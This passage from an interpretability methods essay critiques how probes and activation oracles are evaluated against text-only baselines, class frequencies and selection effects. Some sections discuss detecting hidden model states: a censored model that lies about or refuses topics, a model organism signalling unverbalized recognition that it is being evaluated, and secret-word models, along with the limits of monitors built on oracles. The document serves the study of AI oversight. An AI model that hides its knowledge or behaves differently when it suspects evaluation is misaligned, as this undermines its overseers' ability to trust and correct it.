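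We have more reason to expect a signal for decisions the model makes than for whether its answers are true. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations improved on prompt features by at most 3 percentage points when predicting correctness, and by 7.4 points when predicting whether the model would refuse or make something up. The model computes its decision to refuse, so its activations must contain that decision at some point, but they may not represent whether an answer is true, because that depends on the world.

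### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

A model can also represent something that makes no difference to its answer. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, inserted wrong intermediate results into multi-step arithmetic problems. Probes detected the corrupted problems with an AUC above 0.98 in all five model variants. Among those problems, the same probe scores predicted which ones the model would get wrong at about chance, with AUCs of 0.47 to 0.53. The test is limited, because a probe trained to detect corruption isn't trained to rank one corrupted problem above another. A probe trained to predict failure might have done better.

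Their intervention is more informative. When the probe detected corruption, they had the model redo the previous step and continue from the new result. The probe then fired on 32–39% of the problems instead of 96–100%, but the answers did not improve correspondingly, so removing what the probe detected was not enough to correct the answers.

Laubrock copied activations from the fine-tuned version of a model into its base version, at layer 16 of 32 and only at the positions after the statement. For the negated statements, this raised the base model's d′ from 0.63 to 3.26 in OLMo 2 and from −0.87 to 4.15 in Apertus. The later layers of the base models could therefore produce correct answers from suitable activations. However, the copied activations may already have contained the fine-tuned model's verdict by that depth, so the experiment does not show that the later layers could have used the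 base model's own representation of truth.

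## Whether an oracle's correct answers come from the activations

An activation oracle can have a high d′ without revealing anything that wasn't already in the prompt. Suppose the user writes "I think the answer is B" in every sycophantic case and in no other. An oracle that reconstructs this sentence from the activations can use it to separate the two kinds of case perfectly, as anyone reading the prompt could. Its d′ is then as large as the number of trials allows, but the experiment shows only that the activations encode the words of the prompt.

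Probes can also benefit from such text inversion, but Jakkli and colleagues point out that oracles are especially prone to it because much of their training consists of predicting nearby tokens. Unlike a linear probe, an oracle can also use its own knowledge. It may combine this knowledge with text inversion by recovering a person's name from the activations and then recalling a fact about that person.

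### What each control rules out

Experimenters can test for these alternatives by changing what the oracle receives. The table applies when they score every condition against the labels of the original cases.

| Condition | What the oracle receives | What a lower score here rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own activations | Activations from the case in question | Nothing (this is the score to explain) | Every source |
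| No activations | The question alone | That the question and the oracle's own knowledge are enough | Text inversion |
| Another input's activations | Activations from a different case | That any activations would produce the answer | Text inversion |
| Same tokens, different earlier context | Activations at identical words after a different beginning | That the words at the reading position are enough | Reconstruction of the earlier text |
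| Text only | The target's text, read by a language model | That a reader of the text would do as well | An advantage from the oracle's training alone |
| Adapter off | The case's activations, without the oracle's added weights | That the oracle's training adds nothing | Every source |

Removing the activations is a weak control for many yes/no tests. If every case uses the same question, an oracle without activations receives the same input each time and returns the same logit margin, so its AUC must be 0.5. The control is informative only when the question differs between cases, such as by naming a topic, or when the answer is open-ended. Input without activations is also unlike anything in the oracle's training, which could by itself make the oracle more or less likely to answer.

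Swapping in activations from another input avoids this problem because the format stays normal. The experimenter can score the answers against both the original case's label and the label of the case that supplied the activations, to see which one they follow. Bauer and colleagues used such a swap as one of several criteria when they tried to improve an oracle by reinforcement learning. Scores rose on some of their tasks and fell on others.

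The adapter-off control measures what the oracle's training contributes. It is easy to confuse with removing the activations, but the untrained model still receives them, so the control does not show where the information comes from.

### A benchmark that a reader of the text can pass

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) applied the text-only control to a benchmark from earlier work in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internals but not by prompting the model. In one of the benchmark's tasks, the target model reads a short passage that mentions a country, and the oracle has to name that country's currency. Five other tasks cover foods, athletes' sports and positions, products and stars.

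The oracle was trained with an earlier recipe called Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), which uses only question-and-answer data. For the text-only control, an ordinary copy of the same model read the passage and the question. Averaged over the six tasks, the oracle and the control both scored 0.64 on Llama 3. On Ministral, the oracle scored 0.61 and the control scored 0.68.

The tie on Llama 3 depends on giving each task equal weight, although the tasks range from 36 to 1,344 examples. If tasks are weighted by their number of examples, the oracle leads by 0.71 to 0.66, because it did better on the two large tasks about athletes. On Ministral, the text-only model still leads under this weighting, by 0.69 to 0.66. The scoring also favoured the oracle, because an answer counted only if it appeared within the first 20 tokens, and the untrained model tends to write longer answers. Since a model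 that sees only the text does this well, the test cannot show that the oracle gets information from the activations that is unavailable from the text.

Li and colleagues then checked whether the activations contain enough of the text for inversion to work. They trained a separate model on passages from web searches to reproduce a passage from its layer-15 activations. When given the activations of every token, the model reproduced passages nearly verbatim, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences. The best score on Llama 3 was 13 when the model received only the last token's activation. One reconstruction from the last token kept the sentence about a release in the United States but changed the date from May 2 to September 23, 2003.

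An ordinary Llama 3 that saw only the full reconstructions averaged 0.64 on the six tasks, the same as with the original passages. Text inversion alone could therefore explain the oracle's score. The experiment does not show that the oracle works this way, because a different model reconstructed the passages.

### When the target and the oracle know different things

A better test gives the target model knowledge that the oracle lacks. Li and colleagues invented 72 people, each with a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and fine-tuned target models on 500 short texts about each person. The LIT oracle had no access to these texts. It received activations from the prompt "My name is" followed by the person's name, and had to state an attribute. The data had three versions, and the table gives the results for the country attribute on Llama 3.

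| Version | Example of what the target learned | LIT oracle | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Mohammad Aziz is from Pakistan | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz is from France | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Invented | Gravos Brixuna is from Veloria | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On the plausible version, the oracle did twice as well as the text-only model, and on Ministral it led by 1.00 to 0.03. This lead doesn't show that the oracle read the target's knowledge, because its scores fell to 0.03 on Llama 3 and 0.01 on Ministral when the attributes no longer matched the names. The text-only model had done badly on the plausible version largely because it refused to answer or ran past the 20-token limit. A text-only baseline is therefore useful only if it can answer in the required form.

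When Li and colleagues scored the same kind of answers on the shuffled version against the plausible countries, which this target had never learned, the oracle's answers matched 94% of the time. The oracle had apparently recovered the name and guessed a country to go with it. Removing the activations would not have revealed the guessing, because the oracle would have lost the name too, and its score would have dropped just as if it had been reading the target's knowledge.

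The complete failure on the invented version is harder to interpret. The target had learned the invented facts, getting 50% to 92% of tokens correct depending on the attribute. But the oracle would have had to spell out made-up words like "Veloria" that it had never seen. The facts may also have been absent from the activations, since a model can store a fact in its weights without retrieving it when it processes "My name is".

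In a follow-up, Li and colleagues also trained the oracle on an invented world, with at most ten possible values per attribute. The oracle's accuracy over the six attributes averaged 24% when the target had been trained on the same world and the questions were about people new to the oracle. It averaged 27% when the target was an ordinary Llama 3 that had not been trained on this world and the questions were about people in the oracle's own training data. The people differed between the two conditions, so these percentages are not a matched hit rate and false-alarm rate. Still, a faithful oracle should have scored about zero with the ordinary Llama 3, which had no information about these people.

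Karvonen and colleagues report the opposite result. Their oracles recovered biographical facts that a target model had learned through fine-tuning and that did not appear in the input text. These oracles were trained on much more varied data than LIT, which may explain the difference. A correct answer is much stronger evidence in this design than in the currency task, as long as the fact is hard to guess from the name or general knowledge. Li and colleagues suggest a related test that needs no invented people. Experimenters would collect inputs that the target and the oracle's base model answer differently, then check whether the target's activations move the oracle towards the target's answer.

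### Censored topics and edited reasoning

Jakkli and colleagues ran into the problem of shared knowledge when they studied censorship and asked whether an oracle could detect that Qwen3 was hiding something. Qwen3 has learned facts about the Falun Gong, Tiananmen Square and the Uyghurs that it lies about or refuses to discuss. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3, so it has learned the same facts.

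| Topic | Oracle with activations | Oracle without activations | Ordinary Qwen, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falun Gong | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Tiananmen | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Uyghurs | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

In total, the oracle detected censorship in 5 of 9 attempts with activations and 7 of 9 without. Nine attempts per condition are too few to show that activations make the oracle worse, but these results are no evidence that activations help. Jakkli and colleagues suspect that training as an oracle partly undid the model's censorship, making it reveal the facts more readily whatever its input.

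All nine attempts concern censored answers, so the table contains hit rates but no false-alarm rates. The oracle distinguished sensitive topics from banal ones every time, but it could have done so from the text alone. Suitable trials without censorship would use a version of the target model that answers the same sensitive questions honestly. An oracle that relies only on the topic would wrongly report censorship in those trials.

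Jakkli and colleagues also asked the oracle why a reasoning model was about to backtrack (doubt or revise its last step). They chose 2,300 turns where the reason was not obvious from the preceding text. The oracle's answers were correct and specific in about 10% of them. After they removed the cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text, about 5% remained.

They then took cases the oracle had got right and edited the earlier reasoning so that the model backtracked for a different reason, but kept the tokens at the reading position the same. In one case, the original reasoning checked 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, and the edited version checked only the last digit. The oracle's answer changed accordingly, from algebraic identities to doubt about the other digits. But the words "units digit" came immediately before the reading position.

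Across 15 edited cases, the oracle updated its answer correctly in 8, did not update it in 5, and changed to a wrong answer in 2. All 8 correct updates restated a keyword from just before the reading position. The edits changed the nearby words along with the reason, so these successes don't show whether the oracle reads the model's reason or reconstructs the last sentence. Distinguishing these explanations would require a much earlier edit that leaves the last few sentences unchanged.

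The result also depends on how much text the text-only baseline is given. A language model given only the tokens at the reading position explained none of 181 backtracks, but it explained 51 when the user's prompt was added. On a multiple-choice version with 15 questions, the oracle got 66% right and a language model given only those few tokens got 47%, a difference of three questions. This comparison unfairly favours the oracle, because activations at those tokens carry information about everything before them, so a fair baseline needs the whole text up to that point.

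### The same words after a different beginning

Bauer and colleagues' AObench includes a test called "Not Just Reading Tokens". The oracle receives activations from the same tokens in different preceding contexts, and passes if its answers differ meaningfully. The improved oracle does substantially better on this test than the original. In the forced-token experiment described earlier, the original oracle gave the same classification for 53 of 54 pairs with matching tokens but different contexts.

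Failing this test is more informative than passing it. An oracle that gives the same answer in both contexts is using neither the target's state nor the earlier text. An oracle that gives different answers could be using either, since the activations it reads may allow it to reconstruct the earlier text. In the forced-token experiment, for example, an oracle that recovered the statement of the pool problem could have inferred from it that the length and width were missing. The answers could also differ without being correct.

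No choice of text can fully solve this problem for a single fixed target model. The text and the weights together determine the activations, so with fixed weights, the activations can differ between two cases only if the text differs. Varying the state while keeping the entire text constant requires changing the model's weights or directly changing its activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* includes a condition that varies the weights, in which models with secret words process a fixed neutral response instead of writing their own.

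Jakkli and colleagues changed the activations by adding a vector for the concept "pirate" while the model wrote. At a low strength, the text still read like the model's normal output, and a language model that read it noticed no change, but the oracle described the model as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea and the wonders of the ocean". This is the best evidence in their study that an oracle can detect something a reader of the text cannot. It would be stronger if they had counted how often the oracle gives such answers about the unmodified model.

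Bauer and colleagues tried the most demanding text-only control. They trained a model on the same questions as the oracle but gave it all the text up to the reading position instead of the activations. This model is a copy of the target, so it can compute the same activations itself. It performed about as well as the oracle, although they consider the result too uncertain to count as strong evidence. They also compared the original oracle with Qwen3-8B, which had the full text but no training on the questions. On the backtracking task, the oracle matched Qwen3-8B when given activations from about 20 tokens and beat it when given 50. Some of that lead may come from the oracle's training on similar questions.

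### A marker that records whether the model recognises a test

The controls so far assume that the experimenter knows the target model's true state, but experimenters rarely know what a model believes. For *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues trained a model to signal one belief with a symbol. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 synthetic documents about fictional models that write § whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training removed talk of evaluation from the model's reasoning but kept the symbol in its answers. The symbol's presence or absence then labels each response by whether the model believed it was being evaluated. The oracle is built on the original model, which was not trained on the symbol's meaning.

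The label appears to track recognition of test-like questions. The model wrote the marker on 99.7% of questions from a standard knowledge test and on 14.8% of real user conversations. Telling the model in the system prompt that the interaction was not an evaluation lowered the rate to below 1% on every dataset reported. But the marker did not track suspicions about the user's intent, and was slightly less common on prompts where the original model had expressed them.

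The researchers asked the oracle whether the model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. A forced-choice version of the question added an instruction to answer with one of the two words. They asked each version with the words in both orders, and recorded the difference between the words' logits for each order and the mean of the two differences. Two versions, three layers and three scores gave 18 readouts.

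A constant preference for one position affects accuracy but not the AUC, so averaging over the two orders improves the AUC only if the preference varies between cases or if the second question reduces noise. The best readout used a single order, with "deployment" first.

The next table gives the AUC for predicting the marker from the last token before the model starts reasoning. The probe and the Jacobian Lens readout are also the best of their kind. The Jacobian Lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce later, and this readout compares evaluation-related words with deployment-related ones.

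| Prompts | Oracle | Same readout, adapter off | Probe | Jacobian Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (user conversations) | 0.562 | 0.431 | 0.794 | 0.821 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.716 | 0.196 | 0.850 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.702 | 0.294 | 0.512 | 0.657 |
| Triggers | 0.517 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.632 | 0.362 | 0.661 | 0.717 |

The oracle's median of 0.632 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.48. None of the three methods did better than chance on Triggers, a set of prompts with planted hints of evaluation. The higher scores on BBH are also open to doubt, because the first word of a BBH prompt, "Answer" or "Make", predicts the marker with an AUC of 0.973. Any method that recovers this word could score well on BBH.

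With the adapter off, the same readout has a median of 0.362 because it ranks the cases in reverse. Changing its sign gives 0.638, slightly more than the oracle's score. The untrained model's response to the activations therefore separated the cases about as well, so the low median doesn't show that the oracle's training was essential. But choosing the sign requires labels, so the fairer comparison uses the adapter-off model's best readout from the same 18, without reversing any. This reaches 0.580, so by that measure the oracle's training added 0.05.

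The oracle's ranking also reverses easily. On EvalAwareBench, its AUC fell from 0.702 to 0.332 when the oracle read the start of the reasoning instead of the token just before. At the first token of the BBH prompts, where only those two opening words differ, the AUC was 0.967 without a system prompt and 0.103 with the standard one. The oracle evidently distinguished the two words in both conditions, but which one it associated with evaluation depended on the system prompt.

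### Choosing the best of many readouts

Donnelly and colleagues selected the oracle's best readout by median AUC on the same four benchmarks they report. Even if none of the 18 readouts carried any information, some would score above 0.5 by chance, and they would have selected the one with the highest median.

The study provides a way to estimate the size of this effect. The researchers also scored twelve neutral directions, which have no connection with evaluation. At the position used in the table, the 95th percentile of these directions was 0.692 and their mean 0.523, each taken as the median over the benchmarks. That implies a standard deviation of about 0.10 for the AUC on one benchmark and, if the benchmarks are independent, about 0.056 for the median of four. The highest of 18 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.82 standard deviations above the mean. If uninformative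 oracle readouts vary as much as the neutral directions do, the best of them would have an expected median AUC of

0.5 + 1.82 × 0.056 = 0.60

The researchers also picked the best of eleven positions. By chance alone, the best of all 198 combinations would average about 0.65. This estimate is too high because the readouts overlap, and some are simply averages of others. Even so, a reported best of 0.632 is weak evidence of any ability to detect the marker. The difference of 0.05 between the oracle and the adapter-off model is less distorted, because both went through the same selection.

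The best probe has the same weakness. It scores 0.661, below the 0.692 for the neutral directions. That is a strict standard, though, because few directions would reach the 95th percentile on several benchmarks at once.

The remedy is to choose the readout and the position on data not used to score them. An experimenter can choose them on three of the benchmarks and score them on the fourth, rotating which benchmark is held out. Donnelly and colleagues did something similar when they chose their probes' layers by how well each probe detected spoken evaluation awareness in the original model.

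Selection can also happen within a single case. Li and colleagues tested Patchscopes, which inserts one activation into an untrained model, at every layer in turn, and counted a case as correct if any of the 32 outputs contained the right answer. On the shuffled people, Patchscopes named the right board game 27% of the time. An ordinary model given 32 attempts and no activations did so 19% of the time.

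### Oracles trained on a model that already has the behaviour

Researchers usually test an oracle by training it on a model without the unwanted behaviour, then fine-tuning another copy of the model to have the behaviour and checking whether the oracle detects it. Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues point out that such a starting model may not exist for behaviours that emerge in pretraining. They therefore trained one oracle on a small model with a fixation on Italian food and another on a model with a fixation on military submarines.

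Each oracle was worse than an oracle trained on a clean model at detecting its own base model's fixation, but about as good at detecting the other fixation. This was true across variants that had acquired the fixation through different training methods. Oracles showed a similar deficit with models that keep a secret word, when each oracle was trained on the model it later read.

This could be a loss of sensitivity or a shift in what the oracle mentions by default. The published detection rates cannot distinguish the two because they are hit rates, measured only on models that have the behaviour. Distinguishing them also requires false-alarm rates, which are how often each oracle reports Italian food in models without the fixation. If the affected oracle reports it less often there too, its threshold may simply be higher. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) measures a false-alarm rate by applying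 the judge for one fixation to the oracle's descriptions of models with a different fixation. The same procedure would provide the missing rates here.

Fornasiere and colleagues' explanation fits both possibilities. They describe the activations as the sum of a part that varies with the prompt and a constant part, which in an affected model includes the fixation. The oracle learns to ignore the constant part because no training answer depends on it. It may have lost all sensitivity to that part, or it may only have taken the fixation as its normal level, in which case it should still respond to a model with a stronger fixation. An experimenter could check by giving the oracle models with fixations of graded strength and ranking them by the log-probability of "Italian food".

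*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, the study of secret words, gives some evidence on where the failure occurs. An unaffected oracle can still recover the word from the same activations, and a linear probe can find it inside the failing oracle. Disabling some of the failing oracle's middle and late layers restores its answers. The word therefore reaches the oracle, and something in the later layers keeps it out of the answer. If those layers apply a constant penalty to the word, the oracle has a response bias, which a new threshold could correct. If they scramble the evidence, the output has lost sensitivity and no threshold will help. The failing oracle is usually confident, so a user would get no warning in either case.

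### Where reconstructed text is good enough

Some uses of an oracle do not require it to outperform a reader of the text. Bauer and colleagues argue that, even if a text-trained model matched oracles on every task, it would still be worth knowing that a specific activation contains a specific piece of information. Li and colleagues accept their currency task for the same limited purpose, to test whether the activations still encode the input. An experimenter can use text inversion to measure how long a model retains the user's name, or to find the layer at which it disappears.

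Auditing can also work without privileged access to each individual case. If an auditor compares two models on the same text, a reliable difference between the oracle's answers must come from the models. Oracles can also be convenient. To find a secret word, Karvonen and colleagues only had to take the activation at the token that introduces the assistant's turn and ask, "What is the secret word?", whereas many of the alternative methods needed tools built for the task.

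Text inversion is not enough for a monitor that is supposed to catch what a reader of the transcript would miss. Bauer and colleagues concede that an oracle no better than a text-trained model would have no advantage for that purpose. Text inversion is also not enough to show that a model holds a belief, such as that it is under evaluation, when the prompt alone would lead any reader to the same guess. Showing that requires cases where the text suggests one answer and the model's state another, and where the state is known from something other than the oracle.

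## What class frequencies and input text already predict

An oracle can guess from general knowledge, but a linear probe's prior comes from its training data. The probe learns how often each label occurred and which easily detected features of the text tended to occur with it. Either can give the probe a high score regardless of what the target model computes.

### A score of 90% with no sensitivity

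If 100 of 1,000 test cases have a property, a probe that always answers "absent" gets 90% right. Its hit rate and false-alarm rate are both zero, so it has no sensitivity. A probe that detects 90% of the present cases and raises false alarms on 10% of the absent ones also gets 90% right, but its d′ is 2.56.

The log-linear correction can mislead here. It adds half a trial to each cell, which is a larger share of 100 cases than of 900, so a probe that never answered "present" gets a hit rate of 0.5/101, a false-alarm rate of 0.5/901 and a d′ of 0.68. An analyst can bring d′ back to zero by dividing the same two added trials in proportion to the class sizes, with 0.1 for each cell of the present cases and 0.9 for each cell of the absent ones.

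An accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the share of the most common class. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* adds a second baseline, a classifier trained on the same labels but given only the text of the question. The paper counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that the probe beats both baselines. The text classifier uses TF-IDF, which counts how often each word or word pair occurs in a text and gives less weight to those that occur in most texts. With AUC, only the second baseline matters, because a constant answer scores 0.5 whatever the class frequencies.

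### Control tasks with random labels

In an earlier paper, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested how much a probe can learn without help from the model it reads. Their probes tagged words by part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can succeed on this control task only by memorising each word's tag. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

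| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the large network memorises arbitrary tags so well that its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). It may have been more accurate on the first layer only because individual words are easier to identify there.

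A random-label control cannot rule out that a probe relies on an easy feature that correlates with the property. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) trained probes to recognise ten emotions in descriptions. The best probe reached 63.6% accuracy, compared with 10.6% when the training labels were shuffled and 10.0% expected by chance. A TF-IDF classifier on the descriptions reached 54.6%, so the model's activations account for at most 9 points of the probe's 53-point lead over the shuffled-label control.

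Experimenters can design a control around a known easy feature. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether an activation copied from a model's written reasoning will help the model recover the answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the study's controls shuffles labels only among activations from the same position, which keeps the link between position and success intact. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

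A high score on random labels is also hard to interpret. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe based on prompting the model scored 74.5% on random tags. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another of the paper's tests had indicated the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone. The activations may make the words easier to memorise, even though they do not contain the arbitrary tags.

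### What activations add to a baseline

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that a model's activations cannot hold more information about a label than the input text does, because the model computes them from that text. In their experiments, activations from the language model BERT gave a higher estimate of information about parts of speech than word identity alone did in only five of eleven languages.

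If the input text always contains at least as much information about a property as the model's activations, a probe must be measuring something other than information in this strict sense. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Conditional probing* that it measures how much information a simple reader can use. An encrypted document carries the same information about its topic as the original, but a reader without the key can use only the original. A language model may likewise make a property of the text easy to read.

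They also show why one shouldn't just subtract a baseline's score from the probe's. Suppose 90% of the words in a text have only one possible tag, noun or verb, and the other 10% are equally likely to be either. A baseline that knows each word gets 95% right. Now imagine activations that encode the tag only for the ambiguous words. A probe on them gets those 10% right and guesses on the rest, for a total of 55%. Subtraction gives −40 points, but a probe with access to both sources would get everything right. Conditional probing measures this gain:

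gain = score(baseline and activations) − score(baseline)

For coarse part-of-speech tags in ELMo, subtracting a word-identity baseline from the probe's result gives 0.20 bits of usable information in the first layer and 0.16 in the second. Measuring what each layer adds when the probe also receives word identity gives 0.22 and 0.20 bits. The drop between layers shrinks from 0.04 to 0.02 bits, so much of the apparent loss was information that word identity already supplied.

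The importance of a gain over the baseline depends on how much the baseline missed. In the invented example, a 5-point gain covered everything the baseline had missed, but on another dataset it might cover only a small part.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, supplies such a scale. The title refers to an R² of 0.6. R² is the share of the variance in a numerical target that a prediction explains, so it is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the mean. If T is the target, O a restricted description of the input and I the full input, then

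floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

The term E[Var(T | O)] is the variance in T that remains, on average, once O is known. The floor is therefore the best R² attainable from the restricted description, and the ceiling the best attainable from the whole input. The distance between them is the headroom, and U is the share of it that a probe recovers:

U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

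Garg tested the method on small transformers that combine the results of several simulated studies of one effect. The model sees each study's result and sampling variance, but must infer how much the true effect varies between studies. The probe's target, the logarithm of the total precision, depends on both the sampling variances and the variation between studies. Garg had generated the data, and so could calculate the floor and ceiling exactly. When Garg switched to data with more sampling noise, the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, which without those limits would have looked like a deterioration in the model's representation.

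U before = (0.64 − 0.01) / (0.82 − 0.01) = 0.78

U after = (0.40 − 0.09) / (0.47 − 0.09) = 0.82

The probe recovered about the same share of the information still available in the data. The conditional gain alone would have been misleading, because it fell from 0.58 to 0.31. Headroom can also shrink because the floor rises. If sampling noise completely dominates the target, the sampling variances are enough to predict it, and the floor reaches the ceiling.

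### Four well-known studies

Garg then calculated floors for four influential studies of language models. For each study, Garg trained standard classifiers or regressions on surface features of the input, using the same kind of training data as the probe. Garg set the ceiling to 1. The ceiling is harder to estimate than the floor because predicting a city's location from its name requires knowledge that the training examples do not contain.

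**Places and dates.** Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-2 models at the last token of a name. The probes predicted the coordinates of places, the year a historical figure died, or the date of a work or headline. The text floor uses only sequences of two to four characters in the name. For places around the world and the model with 70 billion parameters, the probe reached 0.91 and the floor 0.61, so

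U = (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 0.30 / 0.39 = 0.77

| Target | Text floor | Probe R², 7B | Probe R², 70B | U, 7B | U, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
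| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

Spelling predicts a surprising amount. The claim about the world map still holds by a wide margin, but the claim about New York does not, because the larger model's score lies inside the floor's 95% interval (0.29 to 0.37) and the smaller model's lies below it. Many New York names contain a borough or a number, and a probe could use these even if the model had no map of the city.

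Gurnee and Tegmark's robustness check supports the same conclusion. Because a probe might piece together a map from facts such as "is in France", they left whole regions out of the training data. For each place, their error measure is the share of places whose predicted locations are closer to its true location than its own is. Random predictions score 0.5. Leaving out a country raised the 70B model's error from 0.07 to 0.16, but leaving out a New York borough raised it from 0.26 to 0.43. Still, a probe that scores below the floor may capture information that the floor lacks, as the example of the ambiguous words showed. A probe given both the spelling and the activations would be a fairer test of whether the model adds any information about New York.

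Li, Hopkins and colleagues reported in 2022 that a model trained on sequences of Othello moves represents the state of the board. A move in Othello places a disc and flips some of the opponent's discs. Garg's strictest floor predicts each square from who played there and when, without simulating flips, and gets 80% of squares right. Part of this accuracy comes from class frequencies, since about 46% of squares are empty and the floor identifies them all. On occupied squares, it is right only 64% of the time.

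A linear probe for black, white or empty gets 74%, which is below the floor (U = −0.30). With the labels "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player to move, a linear probe gets 99% against a floor of 81% (U = 0.92). Turning "mine" into "black" requires combining it with whose turn it is, which a linear probe cannot do because it can only add the two facts together. Conditional probing with linear classifiers supports both results. Adding the activations to the record of moves changed accuracy by −0.1 points for the black/white labels and +18 points for the mine/theirs labels.

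Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that probes can separate true from false statements, and that a probe trained on one kind of statement works on another. Wording alone predicts truth at close to chance on most of their datasets, but with 97% to 99% accuracy on the two datasets about which number is larger or smaller. High probe scores within those two datasets are therefore very little evidence that a probe detects truth rather than wording.

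Transfer between topics is much better evidence. A text classifier trained on the two number datasets labeled 49% of Spanish–English translations correctly, while the published probes labeled 97% correctly. Another text classifier, trained on statements about cities and their negations, labeled 50% of negated translations correctly, while the probes on two sizes of Llama-2 labeled 96% and 99% correctly.

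In other cases, neither the probe nor the text classifier that sets the floor transfers. A text classifier trained on "larger than" statements got 0% of "smaller than" statements right. It separated them perfectly but with the labels reversed, because the same number words now implied the opposite answer. The probe on the 13B model scored 7%, so it may have relied on a similar cue. The probe on the 70B model scored 55%. Garg does not calculate U when a floor is this far below chance, because the "headroom" above it would include the gap between the floor and chance.

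In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a Llama-2 chatbot's activations. One set of probes uses activations taken after an added line in which the chatbot begins to state the attribute. Another set, intended for steering the chatbot, uses activations from the end of the user's last message.

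| Attribute | Text floor (95% interval) | Reading probe | Steering probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe's accuracy lies within the floor's interval. This is because language models played the users and were instructed to make each conversation reflect the assigned attribute. On such data, a probe would reach about 97% accuracy whether the chatbot had formed a detailed picture of its user or merely passed the wording along, so the scores neither prove nor refute an internal model of the user. Accuracy rose in deeper layers, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign against simple copying, but later layers could also just make the same words easier for a linear probe to use.

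Deciding between them requires conversations whose text is less predictive of the label. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an experiment in which all the ripe apples are red. A brain signal for redness then looks like one for ripeness, so the experiment should include ripe green apples. *Structured but Silent* (2026) applies the same principle to probes that predict which capabilities a query calls for. On 220 queries with misleading surface cues, the probes got 79% right and the stronger text baselines about 62%. For user attributes, one could also train on conversations written by one model and test on another's. Under that split the text floor falls to between 0.76 and 0.90, which would leave a probe more room to exceed it.

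### Using a floor together with d′

A text-only floor helps identify the source of the information a probe uses, which d′ and c cannot do. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) shows why a high d′ is not enough. A TF-IDF classifier detected sycophantic responses with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.97, only 0.01 to 0.08 below the probes on the models' activations. An AUC of 0.97 corresponds to a d′ of 2.66. This sensitivity is real and unrelated to response bias, but a classifier can achieve it using word counts alone.

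Comparing a probe's accuracy with a text-only floor can also mislead, because accuracy depends on the decision threshold. Suppose a probe has a d′ of 2 and a criterion of 1, while a text classifier has a d′ of 1.5 and no bias. On a balanced test, the probe gets 73.9% right and the text classifier 77.3%. With a ceiling of 1, U is −0.15, so the probe appears to add nothing. But their AUCs are 0.92 and 0.86, which give a U of about 0.45. The negative value came entirely from the probe's threshold. For two-class problems, calculating both the score and the floor as AUCs and reporting the criterion separately is therefore better.

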